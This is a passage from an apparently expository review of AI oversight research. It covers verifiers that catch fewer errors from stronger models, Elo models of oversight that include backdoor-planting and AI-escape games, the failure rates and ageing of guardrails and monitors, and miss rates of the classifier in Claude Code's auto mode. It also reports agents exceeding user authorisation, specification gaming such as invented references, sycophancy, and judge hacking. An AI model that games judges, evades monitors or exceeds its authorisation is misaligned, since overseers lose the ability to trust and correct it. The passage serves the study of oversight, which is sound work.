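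The same result follows from the odds that an accepted answer is wrong. If c is the catch rate and a is the share of correct answers accepted, then

odds after filtering = odds before filtering × (1 − c)/a.

The multiplier is 0.34 for the weaker model and 0.87 for the stronger one. If the verifier had still caught 68% of the stronger model's mistakes, the error rate among the answers it accepted would have fallen to 3.6%.

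Zhou and colleagues measured this pattern using GPT-4o to filter answers. On 181 fairly easy mathematics problems, Gemma2-9B scored 10.3 percentage points below the larger Gemma2-27B, but filtering reduced the difference to 2.5 points. Filtering most helped models of low to medium strength, whose mistakes were common and easy to catch. With strong models, it raised the share of correct answers by at most about 10 points in any range of difficulty. Replacing GPT-4o with the much weaker Qwen2.5-7B made little difference for these models, because neither verifier helped much.

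### When a better verifier helps

On average across all problems, models that were better at solving them were also better at verifying solutions. But the relationship changed with a problem's difficulty, which Zhou and colleagues defined as the 15 models' average success rate on it. The figures for mathematics were as follows.

| Problems | Attempts that succeeded | Effect of the verifier's own ability |
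|---|---|---|
| Hard | 10–30% | Balanced accuracy levels off at about 65% after some early gains |
| Medium | 40–50% | Balanced accuracy rises steadily with ability (correlation above 0.9) |
| Easy | 80–90% | Balanced accuracy rises steadily until the verifier solves about 90% of the problems, then more steeply |

On some of the hard problems, Qwen3-32B solved about 60% and Qwen2.5-72B about 40%, but both had a balanced accuracy of about 70% at checking answers. Zhou and colleagues suggest that neither model was capable enough to check reliably. On the medium problems, greater ability did help. Qwen3-32B solved about 80% of them and had a balanced accuracy of about 75%, compared with 70% for a model that solved about half.

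Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solved nearly all of the easiest problems, but their balanced accuracy as verifiers differed by about 10 points. A model that can solve a problem may therefore still fail to recognise a wrong solution to it. Testing only whether a verifier can solve the problems would miss this difference.

Some verifiers did worse than chance on hard reasoning questions with only three possible answers. If a verifier always picks a wrong answer and accepts only solutions that match it, it rejects every correct solution. When the model it is judging is also wrong, the two pick the same wrong answer about half the time, so the verifier catches only about half of the wrong solutions. Its balanced accuracy is then about 25%, compared with 50% for a coin flip.

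### Other explanations for the drop

Part of the fall in the catch rate from 68% to 17% may come from verifiers being more lenient with strong models. They accepted slightly more of the strong models' correct answers, so their false alarm rates (the share of correct answers they rejected) also fell. A fair comparison has to hold that rate fixed. Suppose, for illustration, that the share of correct answers accepted rose from 90% to 98%, and that each verdict depends on a normally distributed suspicion score with the same spread for right and wrong answers. At a fixed false alarm rate of 10%, the catch rate would have fallen from 68% to about 43%, which is still a large drop but only about half the reported one.

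Some of the strong models' "errors" may also be correct answers that disagree with a faulty answer key. Zhou and colleagues used several programs and two language models to avoid marking answers wrong because of their format, but all of these checked answers against the same key. Comparing only problems that every model got wrong at least once could have increased the share of such false errors, because correct answers are always marked wrong when the key is faulty.

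A simple calculation shows how much mislabelling could matter. If a share s of the strong model's supposed errors are actually correct, and the verifier rejects 5% of those, the measured catch rate is

(1 − s)·c + 0.05·s,

where c is the catch rate on real errors. With a measured rate of 17%, c is 20% if a fifth of the supposed errors are mislabelled and 29% if half are. To explain the entire drop from 68%, about 81% would have to be mislabelled. Faulty keys could therefore exaggerate the result but are unlikely to have created it. They matter more as models improve, because real errors become rarer and the faulty keys remain.

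The example may also be extreme because the verifier and the stronger model both come from Alibaba. Lu and colleagues found that verifiers accept more wrong answers from models in their own family, but they count Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 as separate families, so that result doesn't directly apply to this pair. They also found that, across families, verifiers accept more wrong answers from models whose solutions resemble their own. This could make the 17% unusually low, but similarity between two Alibaba models can't explain why catch rates also fell for verifiers from other companies.

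The models date from 2024 and 2025, and most of the verifiers did not reason at length. Zhou and colleagues also tested two Qwen3 models that did. Their catch rates rose as problems became easier, unlike those of the other verifiers, which did not rise consistently, but still fell as the answering models grew stronger. This decline also occurred with the much larger Qwen3-235B and when the researchers changed the verifiers' instructions. Current models are far more capable than any of these, so the exact percentages probably don't apply to them. The explanation based on surface errors could still apply, because it depends on the overseen model making fewer obvious mistakes.

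### Turning a capability gap into a probability

Zhou and colleagues measured catch rates for particular pairs of models. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to find a general formula. They treat oversight as a game that either the judge or the overseen model wins, and give each a rating on the Elo scale used in chess. The probability that the judge wins is

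p = 1 / (1 + 10<sup>(E<sub>O</sub> − E<sub>J</sub>)/400</sup>),

where E<sub>J</sub> is the judge's rating at this game and E<sub>O</sub> is the overseen model's. If the ratings are equal, the judge wins half the time. A judge 200 points behind wins 24% of the time, and one 400 points behind wins 9%.

These ratings depend on general capability, which Engels and colleagues measured with scores from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' replies. In their model, a player's rating at a game is flat until the player is capable enough to play, then rises linearly with capability, and levels off when further capability no longer helps. They first tested this on a counting game with a known winning strategy. Ratings followed roughly the predicted shape, with a plateau among the models that had found the strategy.

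On the rising part of the line, let a judge with general capability g have the rating a<sub>J</sub> + m<sub>J</sub>·g. An overseen model that is Δ points more capable has the rating a<sub>O</sub> + m<sub>O</sub>·(g + Δ). The difference between them is

E<sub>O</sub> − E<sub>J</sub> = (a<sub>O</sub> − a<sub>J</sub>) + (m<sub>O</sub> − m<sub>J</sub>)·g + m<sub>O</sub>·Δ.

The effect of the capability gap Δ therefore depends on m<sub>O</sub>, which measures how much extra capability helps a model get past the judge. If m<sub>O</sub> is zero, a stronger overseen model is no harder to judge. The judge's chances can also change through the middle term, even if the gap stays the same, because general progress may help one side more than the other.

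Engels and colleagues estimated the lines from four games.

| Game | What the judge has to do | Judge's rating as capability rises | Overseen model's rating as capability rises | Estimated success with a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the one hidden attacker in a group | Rises faster | Rises | 13.5% |
| Debate | Pick the correct side after reading a debate | Rises | About flat | 51.7% |
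| Backdoor Code | Spot a flaw planted in a program | Rises slightly | Rises steeply | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-play | Rises | About flat | 9.4% |

A judge who guesses wins half of the debates, so 51.7% is close to chance. The percentages are also for the best available chain of judges, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. Every step has to succeed, so the chain's probability of success is the product of each step's probability of success.

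Whether a chain helps depends on which side has the advantage in the game. Suppose both ratings rise one point for each point of general capability, and the final model is 400 points more capable than the first judge. If equally capable players are evenly matched, a single step succeeds 9% of the time and a chain of two 200-point steps succeeds only 6% of the time. If the judge has a 400-point advantage over an equally capable opponent, a single step succeeds 50% of the time and the two-step chain 58%.

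The estimates for a 400-point gap go well beyond the data. The general ratings of the models in the experiments ranged from 1103 to 1377, so no judge faced a gap of more than 274 points. Engels and colleagues assumed that the fitted lines continue straight beyond that range.

In Backdoor Code, the judge also won whenever the other model failed to produce a working backdoor, so its success rate does not measure how often it caught backdoors. Among backdoors that worked, those written by more capable models were no more likely to escape notice. This seems to conflict with the results of Zhou and colleagues, but the tasks were different. Engels and colleagues asked models to plant flaws in short programs, and they acknowledge that the flaws were often obvious to people. The wrong answers in the 15-model experiment were mistakes the models made while trying to answer correctly.

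### Following a stronger model's reasoning

A strong model could make its mistakes easier to catch by writing out its reasoning in steps that a weaker model can follow. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, tested how well 12 open reasoning models do this, using about 84,000 pieces of reasoning on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and logic puzzles from the LSAT, the American law school admission test.

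They first tested whether weaker models could use the reasoning. They took solutions that reached the correct answer, showed a small model the first few steps, and let it finish the problem. They repeated this with longer and longer portions of each solution and averaged the small model's success across them, a measure they call *transfer utility*. A solution scores low if it leaves out steps or reveals the key idea only at the end.

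More accurate models tended to have slightly lower transfer utility (correlation −0.39). OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate of the 12, at 81%, but came 11th for transfer utility. Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1 were clear exceptions, coming first and third with accuracies of 70%. Their solutions were long and repetitive, while GPT-OSS-120B wrote more concisely. The amount of work a model writes out may therefore affect transfer utility as much as its capability does.

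Roytburg and colleagues then had small models judge whether each piece of reasoning was correct. The *natural errors* were mistakes that the reasoning models had made on problems most of them failed. The *injected errors* came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which inserted one mistake into a correct solution and carried it through to a wrong final answer.

In mathematics, the results support the idea that checking is easier than solving. Phi-3-Mini, a Microsoft model with 3.8 billion parameters, solved 21% of the problems, but its balanced accuracy as a judge was 87% with injected errors and 79% with natural ones. On the science questions, its balanced accuracy was only 57% and 54%, respectively, as one would expect if checking the answers requires knowledge that isn't in the reasoning.

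Catch rates for individual models' mathematical errors differed much more than these averages suggest. The second judge in the table, OLMo-3-7B, has 7 billion parameters.

| Overseen model (average accuracy on the three tests) | Phi-3-Mini, injected errors | Phi-3-Mini, natural errors | OLMo-3-7B, injected errors | OLMo-3-7B, natural errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B (81%) | 77% | 35% | 68% | 14% |
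| Kimi-K2-Thinking (70%) | 88% | 73% | not reported | 23% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (70%) | 83% | 81% | 78% | 39% |
| Gemma-3-27B (53%) | 77% | 75% | 75% | 80% |
| Gemma-3-12B (49%) | 76% | 72% | 71% | 78% |

OLMo-3-7B caught most of the weaker Gemma models' natural errors but few of the stronger models', which matches the pattern Zhou and colleagues found. Phi-3-Mini also did badly on GPT-OSS-120B's own mistakes, but it caught most of those by Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1. Across the reasoning models, higher transfer utility in mathematics correlated with a larger share of correct flags from Phi-3-Mini, but this doesn't show that training a model to write more useful steps would make its mistakes easier to find.

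Most of these differences did not appear when the judges were tested on injected errors. Both judges caught between 66% and 88% of those errors, regardless of which reasoning model had written the original solution. A developer who tested OLMo-3-7B only on injected errors would expect it to catch 68% of GPT-OSS-120B's mathematical mistakes, nearly five times the share it actually caught.

On the LSAT puzzles, natural errors were easier to catch than injected ones in most comparisons. Phi-3-Mini caught 35% of the errors injected into GPT-OSS-120B's solutions but 91% of that model's natural errors. The natural errors came from problems that most models failed, so the judge may have responded to signs that a problem was hard rather than to the mistake itself. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* recommends measuring a judge's blind spots on the overseen model's own mistakes,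 because injected errors can make the judge look better or worse than it is.

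## Small guardrail and monitor models: their errors and how they age

Developers usually make a guardrail by training a small language model on examples that do and do not break a policy. How well it works depends on how closely the violations it encounters resemble those examples. The resemblance can fade as policies change, users ask for new things, and the monitored model improves. Many monitors of AI agents have the same weakness, although some are general-purpose models given written instructions rather than models trained for the task.

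### From a written policy to a threshold

A guardrail starts from a policy that lists what is forbidden. In *POLY-GUARD*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark for guardrails from more than 150 policy documents in eight domains, including finance, law and social media. They used GPT-4o to extract over 1,000 specific rules from these documents. Other language models then wrote examples that broke a given rule and harmless examples on the same topic, producing more than 100,000 labelled examples in total. A company training a guardrail needs a similar collection, though it can be much smaller. Pham and colleagues trained their guardrail on 1,000 safety cases, which they rewrote in several formats.

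The next step is fine-tuning, in which the developer continues the training of an existing model on the labelled examples. For each example i, the model outputs a probability p<sub>i</sub>(y) that the correct label is y, either safe or unsafe. The basic procedure adjusts the model to reduce the average loss

L = −(1/N) Σ log p<sub>i</sub>(y<sub>i</sub>),

where N is the number of examples and y<sub>i</sub> is the correct label of example i. If the model gives an unsafe example a 90% probability of being unsafe, the example adds 0.11 to the sum. If the model gives it only 10%, it adds 2.30. Confident mistakes therefore have the most influence on training.

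Finally, the operator chooses a threshold, such as the score that only 1% of a set of harmless prompts exceed. From then on, the guardrail applies the policy as it was represented in the training examples. Some guardrails also take a written policy as input with each request, but they may not be able to apply a policy unlike those in their training data.

### Why a guardrail learns the look of old violations

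A guardrail model's training loss depends only on whether it labels the training examples correctly, so any feature that separates the harmful examples from the harmless ones will reduce it. Suppose every training example that mentions a casino is harmful and all the harmless ones are about cooking or travel. A model can reach a very low loss by flagging the word "casino". In use, it would block someone who mentions a casino when asking for help to stop gambling, and pass a betting tip that doesn't mention casinos.

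Better examples reduce this problem. Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, describe a guardrail with 1.7 billion parameters that the security company Sangfor runs in production. When they add a new category of harm, they generate about 4,000 examples. Half are harmless but on the same topic as the harmful ones, so the model cannot separate the two by topic alone.

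This works only for categories someone has thought to include. In one example, a bank noticed that the guardrail was letting through requests for help with gambling, a subject it had never been trained to treat as forbidden. A system that searches for strange-looking inputs would also have missed these requests, because they used ordinary language.

A guardrail's performance depends on the format of its input as well as the subject. Most guardrails learn from single prompts and replies, but an operator may want to use them on long records of an agent's actions. Pham and colleagues added formats and objectives to the training of a 0.6-billion-parameter guardrail. This raised its F1 by an average of 45 points on three benchmarks with unfamiliar formats or policies, but barely changed its F1 on ordinary prompts and replies. The original guardrail's good results on familiar inputs therefore did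 little to indicate how badly it would do on unfamiliar ones.

A guardrail's confidence can be just as misleading on unfamiliar inputs. Every public guardrail that Pham and colleagues tested had an average gap of more than 30 points between its confidence and its accuracy on at least one of the three benchmarks. This matters to an operator who plans to send only low-confidence cases to a better judge.

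### Uneven catch rates across subjects

Kang and colleagues tested 19 guardrails on their examples. Catch rates varied greatly, both between guardrails and between subjects for the same guardrail.

| Guardrail | Messaging | Finance | Law | Code | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3B (IBM) | 82% | 86% | 74% | 55% | 90% |
| WildGuard (AllenAI) | 85% | 77% | 64% | 50% | 86% |
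| LLM Guard with GPT-4o | 78% | 76% | 56% | 33% | 90% |
| Llama Guard 4 (Meta) | 55% | 61% | 66% | 29% | 76% |
| Azure Content Safety (Microsoft) | 13% | 0% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 2% |

A guardrail that catches almost no violations may still be able to recognise them, because its developers may have trained it to enforce a different policy. Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, treat this mismatch as a common cause of failure. They added a small component that reads a classifier's internal representations and estimates how likely the classifier's verdict is to disagree with the operator's policy. By reversing the verdicts most likely to be wrong, they caught up to 81% of the unsafe content the classifier had missed, without retraining it.

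In the social media domain, the 19 guardrails had an average precision of 70% and caught an average of 48% of violations. Kang and colleagues conclude that guardrails tend to keep false alarms low and miss more violations as a result. But half of the benchmark's examples are safe, so a guardrail with those two figures would still flag about 20% of safe examples. At the same rates, if only one output in 1,000 were bad, its precision would fall to about 0.2%. The benchmark's safe examples are deliberately close to violations, so false alarms should be less common on ordinary traffic.

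The paper also reports that small guardrails sometimes outperform larger ones, but one of its two examples is misleading. The one-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3 had a higher average F1 than the eight-billion-parameter version (0.485 against 0.423), but its precision was about 50% in every domain, which is what random flagging would produce on a balanced test. Flagging more often can raise F1, and a guardrail that flagged every example would score 0.67. None of the 19 guardrails reached that score on code.

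Size seems to matter less than training data. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) compared guardrails before and after fine-tuning on the kind of data used to test them. The accuracy of the one-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 rose from 45% to 88%. After fine-tuning, eight guardrails with between 0.6 billion and 9 billion parameters all scored between 87% and 89%. These figures are for familiar kinds of violation, so they don't show that a small guardrail would do as well as a large one on new kinds.

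A newer version of a guardrail can also be worse in some areas. On Instagram's policy, the average F1 of the Llama Guard series rose from 0.29 in version 1 to 0.61 in version 4. Most of the largest gains were in categories that early versions handled badly, such as misinformation, where F1 rose from 0.05 to 0.69. On hate speech, F1 fell slightly from version 3 to version 4. The decline was much larger on rules based on the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, where version 2 caught 60% of violations and version 4 caught 3%. An operator who upgraded because of the higher average could have lost almost all coverage of those rules.

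### Explicit and implicit misbehaviour

Monitors of AI agents often have to detect misbehaviour that breaks no obvious rule. For AutoMonitor-Bench, Yang and colleagues paired each of 1,505 examples of misbehaviour with a harmless response to the same request, giving 3,010 samples in three categories.

Safety and permission violations include harmful replies and insecure code. In sycophancy and bias cases, a hint in the request pulls the model towards a wrong answer. The researchers kept only cases where the same model had answered correctly without the hint. *Specification gaming* means passing a task's test without doing the intended work. In one example, a user asks for a memo with academic references and mentions that nobody will check whether they are real, and the model invents them.

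The 22 monitors had miss rates from below 10% to about 70%. Those that missed less tended to raise more false alarms (correlation −0.54). On the fitted trend line, a monitor that misses 30% of misbehaviour has a false alarm rate of about 36%, which gives a balanced accuracy of 67%. Much of the difference between monitors may come from how readily they flag anything, though a few did fairly well on both measures.

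Monitors caught safety violations most easily, particularly when told to quote evidence. That instruction also produced many more false alarms, perhaps because it encouraged monitors to find something suspicious in harmless text. Monitors often missed sycophancy, which may leave no single sentence to quote. Results on specification gaming varied widely between monitors.

The researchers then tested whether training on violations that are easy to collect would help with violations that are harder to collect. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a model with four billion parameters, on 153,581 examples of safety violations, sycophancy and harmless behaviour. The training data had no category for specification gaming.

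| Test cases | Category in training data | Miss rate before and after | False alarm rate before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety violations in code | Yes | 59% → 0% | 29% → 2% |
| Safety violations in replies | Yes | 17% → 12% | 51% → 17% |
| Sycophancy in question answering | Yes | 54% → 17% | 5% → 16% |
| Sycophancy in reasoning | Yes | 62% → 17% | 6% → 25% |
| Specification gaming in code | No | 49% → 70% | 35% → 7% |
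| Specification gaming in question answering | No | 33% → 35% | 11% → 2% |

The monitor's results on insecure code were near-perfect, but it may have learned to recognise patterns specific to how that code was generated rather than security flaws in general. The test examples came from existing synthetic datasets, and the researchers built the training examples by the same methods.

On specification gaming in code, the training did less harm than the higher miss rate suggests. The fine-tuned monitor flagged much less work, both good and bad, and its balanced accuracy rose slightly, from 58% to 62%. As an illustration, if suspicion scores were normally distributed with the same spread for good and bad work, the original monitor would have caught about 14% of the gaming at the fine-tuned monitor's false alarm rate of 7%. The fine-tuned monitor caught 30%. The training may therefore have helped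 a little, but an operator who installed the fine-tuned monitor as it was would have missed 70% of the gaming.

Training on a single category could be much worse. A monitor trained only on sycophancy in question answering caught 93% of specification gaming in code but also flagged 89% of the harmless examples.

### Published error rates of a deployed classifier

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an "auto mode" in which a classifier approves or blocks actions that would otherwise need the user's permission. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, a general-purpose model, with a written policy in its instructions. It reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations. It first checks each action with a fast filter that leans towards blocking. If the filter flags an action, a slower stage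 reasons about it before deciding whether to block it.

| Test set | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions by employees' agents | 8.5% false alarms | 0.4% false alarms |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised | 6.6% missed | 17% missed |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data outside | 1.8% missed | 5.7% missed |

With only 52 cases, a measured miss rate of 17% is compatible with a true rate of about 9% to 30%. The cases came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. Dangerous actions that nobody noticed are missing from the test set, and the classifier might be worse at catching those.

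In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it. For example, a user's request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) does not clearly authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history.

By August 2026 Anthropic had also compared its classifier with human testers. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which 1,053 paid testers each received one clearly dangerous request among ordinary ones. The testers blocked 13.6% of the dangerous requests, while the classifier blocked 89%. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than a developer protecting real code.

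Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, also tested the classifier on synthetic attacks. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, largely by giving it more information about the environment, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Anthropic warns that the 7% figure does not apply to real traffic.

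The miss rate was far higher on deliberately ambiguous tasks that placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side. *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, besthub.dev's summary of a separate experiment, reports that auto mode missed 81% of unauthorised actions and blocked 20% of authorised ones. Claude Opus, with human checks, supplied the correct verdicts. Some of the misses never reached the classifier, because auto mode permits certain actions without consulting it. Among the kinds of action the classifier does review, the miss rate was still 70%.

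These miss rates range from under 6% to 81% for much the same system, so an operator needs to know which kind of danger a figure refers to before relying on it.

### New kinds of harm after release

A guardrail can become outdated even if the model it oversees never changes. At Sangfor, staff used to find each new threat, label examples, retrain the guardrail and release it again, which took a few days to two weeks. They could handle three or four new scenarios a month. Ming and colleagues automated most of this cycle, cutting the time for a new threat from 40–90 hours to 16–24, with about two hours of human work. Over two months, the system handled 14 of 15 new scenarios without anyone taking over.

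To find subjects missing from the guardrail's training data, the system converts each conversation into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measures its average distance to the ten closest training examples. It sets aside the conversation if that distance is greater than the same measure for 99% of the training examples. If at least 30 of these conversations form a cluster, people decide whether the cluster represents a new harm or a harmless change in what users talk about.

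This method can find unfamiliar topics, but it is less suited to finding subtle flaws in familiar work. A program with a hidden error may be very close in meaning to thousands of correct programs in the training data. Hidden errors are also the kind more likely to remain as models improve.

### Judges trained on weaker models' answers

Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, measured how well fine-tuned judges perform when the model they oversee improves. They divided nine language models into a weak group, which solved 17% to 26% of a set of competition mathematics problems, and a strong group, which solved 42% to 50%. Most of the strong models were also newer.

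Each judge saw a problem and two answers from the same model, one correct and one wrong, and had to choose the correct one. The researchers showed every pair in both orders and counted a success only if the judge chose correctly both times, so a judge guessing at random would score 25%. The researchers trained three models as judges in three ways, using either weak or strong models' answers, and tested them on new problems. The weak and strong models answered the same problems, so differences in the problems could not explain differences in the scores.

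Let Acc<sub>strong</sub>(J<sub>weak</sub>) be the accuracy on strong models' answers of a judge trained on weak models' answers, and name the other combinations in the same way. The paper defines

FutureProof = Acc<sub>strong</sub>(J<sub>weak</sub>) − Acc<sub>weak</sub>(J<sub>weak</sub>)

RefreshAdvantage = Acc<sub>strong</sub>(J<sub>strong</sub>) − Acc<sub>strong</sub>(J<sub>weak</sub>).

FutureProof is the change in accuracy when a judge trained on weaker models' answers grades stronger models' answers. RefreshAdvantage is the accuracy gained on those stronger answers by training the judge on strong models' answers instead. In mathematics, FutureProof was negative in all nine cases, with losses of 0.9 to 6.2 points, while RefreshAdvantage was always positive, with gains of 0.3 to 7.6 points. The table gives the scores for judges trained both to imitate correct verdicts and to prefer them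 to wrong ones.

| Judge | Untrained, weak answers | Untrained, strong answers | Trained on weak, tested on weak | Trained on weak, tested on strong | Trained on strong, tested on strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30.8% | 27.8% | 58.5% | 55.3% | 59.3% |
| Ministral-8B | 33.8% | 29.1% | 56.7% | 53.3% | 60.9% |
| Mistral-24B | 40.8% | 38.0% | 71.4% | 65.2% | 71.1% |

FutureProof can reflect the difficulty of the answers as well as the ageing of the judge. Trained judges did worse on strong models' answers by an average of 3.6 points, but untrained judges, which had no old training data to go out of date, also did worse, by an average of 3.5. The loss could therefore come mostly from the difficulty of the answers, which fits the evidence that stronger models' mistakes are harder to recognise.

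RefreshAdvantage is better evidence of ageing because it compares two judges on the same answers. On average, training on strong models' answers improved accuracy on those answers by 4.1 points but reduced it on weak models' answers by 1.1 points. If strong answers had simply been better training material, accuracy should have risen on both.

Singh and colleagues also tried updating old judges by training them further on strong models' answers, for about a third as long as the original training. They conclude that this largely removes the advantage of training a new judge from scratch, but their raw scores do not support that. On strong models' answers, the three updated judges scored 3.3, 0.0 and 0.7 points higher than the old ones, while judges trained from scratch scored 7.0, 4.3 and 4.4 points higher.

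New questions reduced accuracy more than new models did. In mathematics, trained judges were less accurate on unseen problems than on fresh answers to training problems in 17 of 18 comparisons, by as much as 10.2 points and by 4.9 on average. Untrained judges' accuracy differed by only 0.3 points on average between the two sets, so the unseen problems were not much harder. The trained judges had apparently learned something about particular problems, such as their correct answers, that did not help with others.

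### When an update moves the scores

Some guardrails use a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads the overseen model's internal activations instead of its text. A probe takes very little compute to run, but replacing the overseen model changes the activations it reads. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) kept probes and their thresholds fixed across 16 updates of public models. Each threshold was meant to flag 1% of harmless prompts.

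In 10 of 18 tests, the false alarm rate at least doubled after the update, and in the worst case it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. In one test, it fell by at least half. Yet the AUC, which measures how well scores separate harmful prompts from harmless ones, changed by at most 0.0058 across the 18 tests.

Both results are possible because the AUC depends only on the order of the scores. If harmless prompts' scores are normally distributed, a threshold that flags 1% of them is about 2.3 standard deviations above their average. An update that raises every score by 1.3 standard deviations leaves the order unchanged but puts about 15% of harmless prompts above the threshold. The real updates also changed the spread of the scores, so a simple shift does not fully explain the results.

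This kind of ageing is easy to repair. Shire and Kim ran stored harmless prompts through the updated model and reset the threshold, which brought false alarms back to about 1% without newly labelled examples.

*I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026) found much worse damage from artificial drift in the numbers a safety classifier reads. Classifiers failed once the drift reached about 1% to 2%, and the paper recommends retraining them with every model update. The real updates that Shire and Kim studied did far less harm to the order of the scores. In either case, checking the threshold after each update is essential, but retraining may not always be necessary.

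### From exam questions to safety policies

The judges in Singh and colleagues' experiment had to find the correct answer to a difficult problem, while many guardrails only have to recognise forbidden content. Losses also varied by subject. On multiple-choice questions from fields such as law and psychology, FutureProof losses were only 0.1 to 1.8 points, and retraining gained 1.3 to 4.4 points. Losses may be smaller still for a guardrail that detects openly stated threats or insults.

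A guardrail that reads users' prompts judges what people write, so replacing the overseen model with a more capable one does not directly make the prompts harder to classify, though users may start asking for different things. The results apply more directly to guardrails that read a model's replies and to monitors that read an agent's work.

In other ways the experiment may understate the problem. The strong models date from 2024 and early 2025 and solved roughly twice as many problems as the weak ones, so the results provide little evidence about larger gaps. The judges also compared two answers, one of which was certain to be correct. A monitor usually sees a single piece of work, which may or may not have something wrong with it. It also needs a threshold for flagging work, and that threshold can misclassify work even if the monitor still ranks good work above bad.

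Retraining also needs correct labels. Singh and colleagues had an answer key for every problem, so they could label a strong model's answers as easily as a weak one's. A company monitoring an agent's work on a large software project has no such key. If people or older judges cannot recognise the new model's mistakes, they will label some of those mistakes as good work, and the retrained judge will learn to accept them.

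### Violations that stay visible

Some violations remain easy to recognise however capable the model that produces them. If a bank forbids its chatbot to give betting advice, a reply that recommends a bet breaks the rule whether a weak or a strong model wrote it. The guardrail only has to detect the recommendation, not assess whether the bet is a good one. Such a guardrail still needs updating when the policy changes, but a more capable chatbot is not by itself a reason to distrust the guardrail.

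Other verdicts, such as whether a program works or a medical claim is true, depend on things the text doesn't state. In Kang and colleagues' tests on Instagram's policy, the average F1 was 0.72 for hate speech but 0.27 for identity misrepresentation, where an ordinary message may be a violation because of who sent it. Even the hate speech score was far from perfect, so small guardrails may not do a task well even if it gets no harder as the models they judge improve.

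Biological screening is an extreme case, because a dangerous design may look like any other to a judge without the relevant knowledge. *BioFirewall* (2026) tested general-purpose models on stand-ins for toxins. Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged 1 of 100. The more capable Claude Opus 4.8 flagged 11 of the 29 it agreed to assess, with no false alarms. DeepSeek-v4-flash flagged 78% of those it assessed, but also 18% of the harmless items. The figures leave out cases where a model declined to answer, so the models are hard to compare, but several clearly missed most of the stand-ins they assessed.

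A single decision can combine an easy judgement with a hard one. Claude Code's classifier could usually tell that a command was destructive, but was less reliable at judging whether the user had consented. Anthropic has since removed the question of consent from some decisions. The classifier is now supposed to block any attempt to send code or secrets to an outside destination, even if the user asked for it. Users who want to send them anyway must run the command themselves or leave auto mode. Anthropic also tells the classifier whether a destination is public or private, so it doesn't have to guess. Blocking these attempts regardless of consent will stop some legitimate work, but a more capable agent can't get around the rule just by having a more plausible reason for the action.

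## What happens when a model is trained against a weak judge

When a judge's scores serve as training rewards, training steers the model towards anything that raises those scores, including answers the judge wrongly scores highly. *Judge hacking* is when a model learns to win the judge's approval without doing better work. This can happen without the model intending to deceive anyone, because training reinforces answers that fool the judge.

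### How training finds the judge's errors

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, used a typical procedure. In each training step, a model wrote eight answers to each of eight maths problems. A judge read every answer without seeing the correct one and had to say whether the final answer was right. Wang turned the judge's relative preference for "Yes" over "No" into a score between 0 and 1. The procedure then compared each answer with the others for the same problem:

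advantage = (score − average of the eight scores) / standard deviation of the eight scores.

Finally, it adjusted the model to make answers with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. The judge never changed.

Suppose the judge gives every answer either a high score or a low one. If two of the eight answers are correct, and the judge gives high scores to both and to one wrong answer, all three have an advantage of 1.29, so training reinforces the wrong answer as strongly as the correct ones. If the problem is so hard that all eight answers are wrong, and only one gets a high score, its advantage is 2.65, so training reinforces that wrong answer about twice as strongly as the one in the first case.

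Over many problems, the judge's acceptance rate is

acceptance rate = p·a + (1 − p)·m,

where p is the share of answers that are correct, a is the share of correct answers the judge accepts, and m is its miss rate, the share of wrong answers it accepts. Training can raise the acceptance rate by teaching the model to solve more problems, which raises p, or by making its wrong answers more convincing, which raises m. Different problems require different mathematical skills, but one way of fooling the judge may work on all of them.

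Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, found signs of this difference. A model that they rewarded for correct answers received much more reward on its training problems than on new ones. This gap was much smaller when a judge supplied the rewards. They suggest that a judge's errors vary less from question to question than mathematical skills do.

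People gamed essay-scoring software in a similar way. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2023) found that training against a learned reward model first improved the true quality of a model's answers and then reduced it, and that the decline was smaller with larger reward models. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) showed that human judges are vulnerable too, because training on their feedback can produce answers that are convincing but wrong.

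### A Gemini model and its weaker judge

Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition mathematics. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that they kept fixed. It gave eight independent verdicts on each solution, and the reward was the share that accepted the solution. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only to monitor training.

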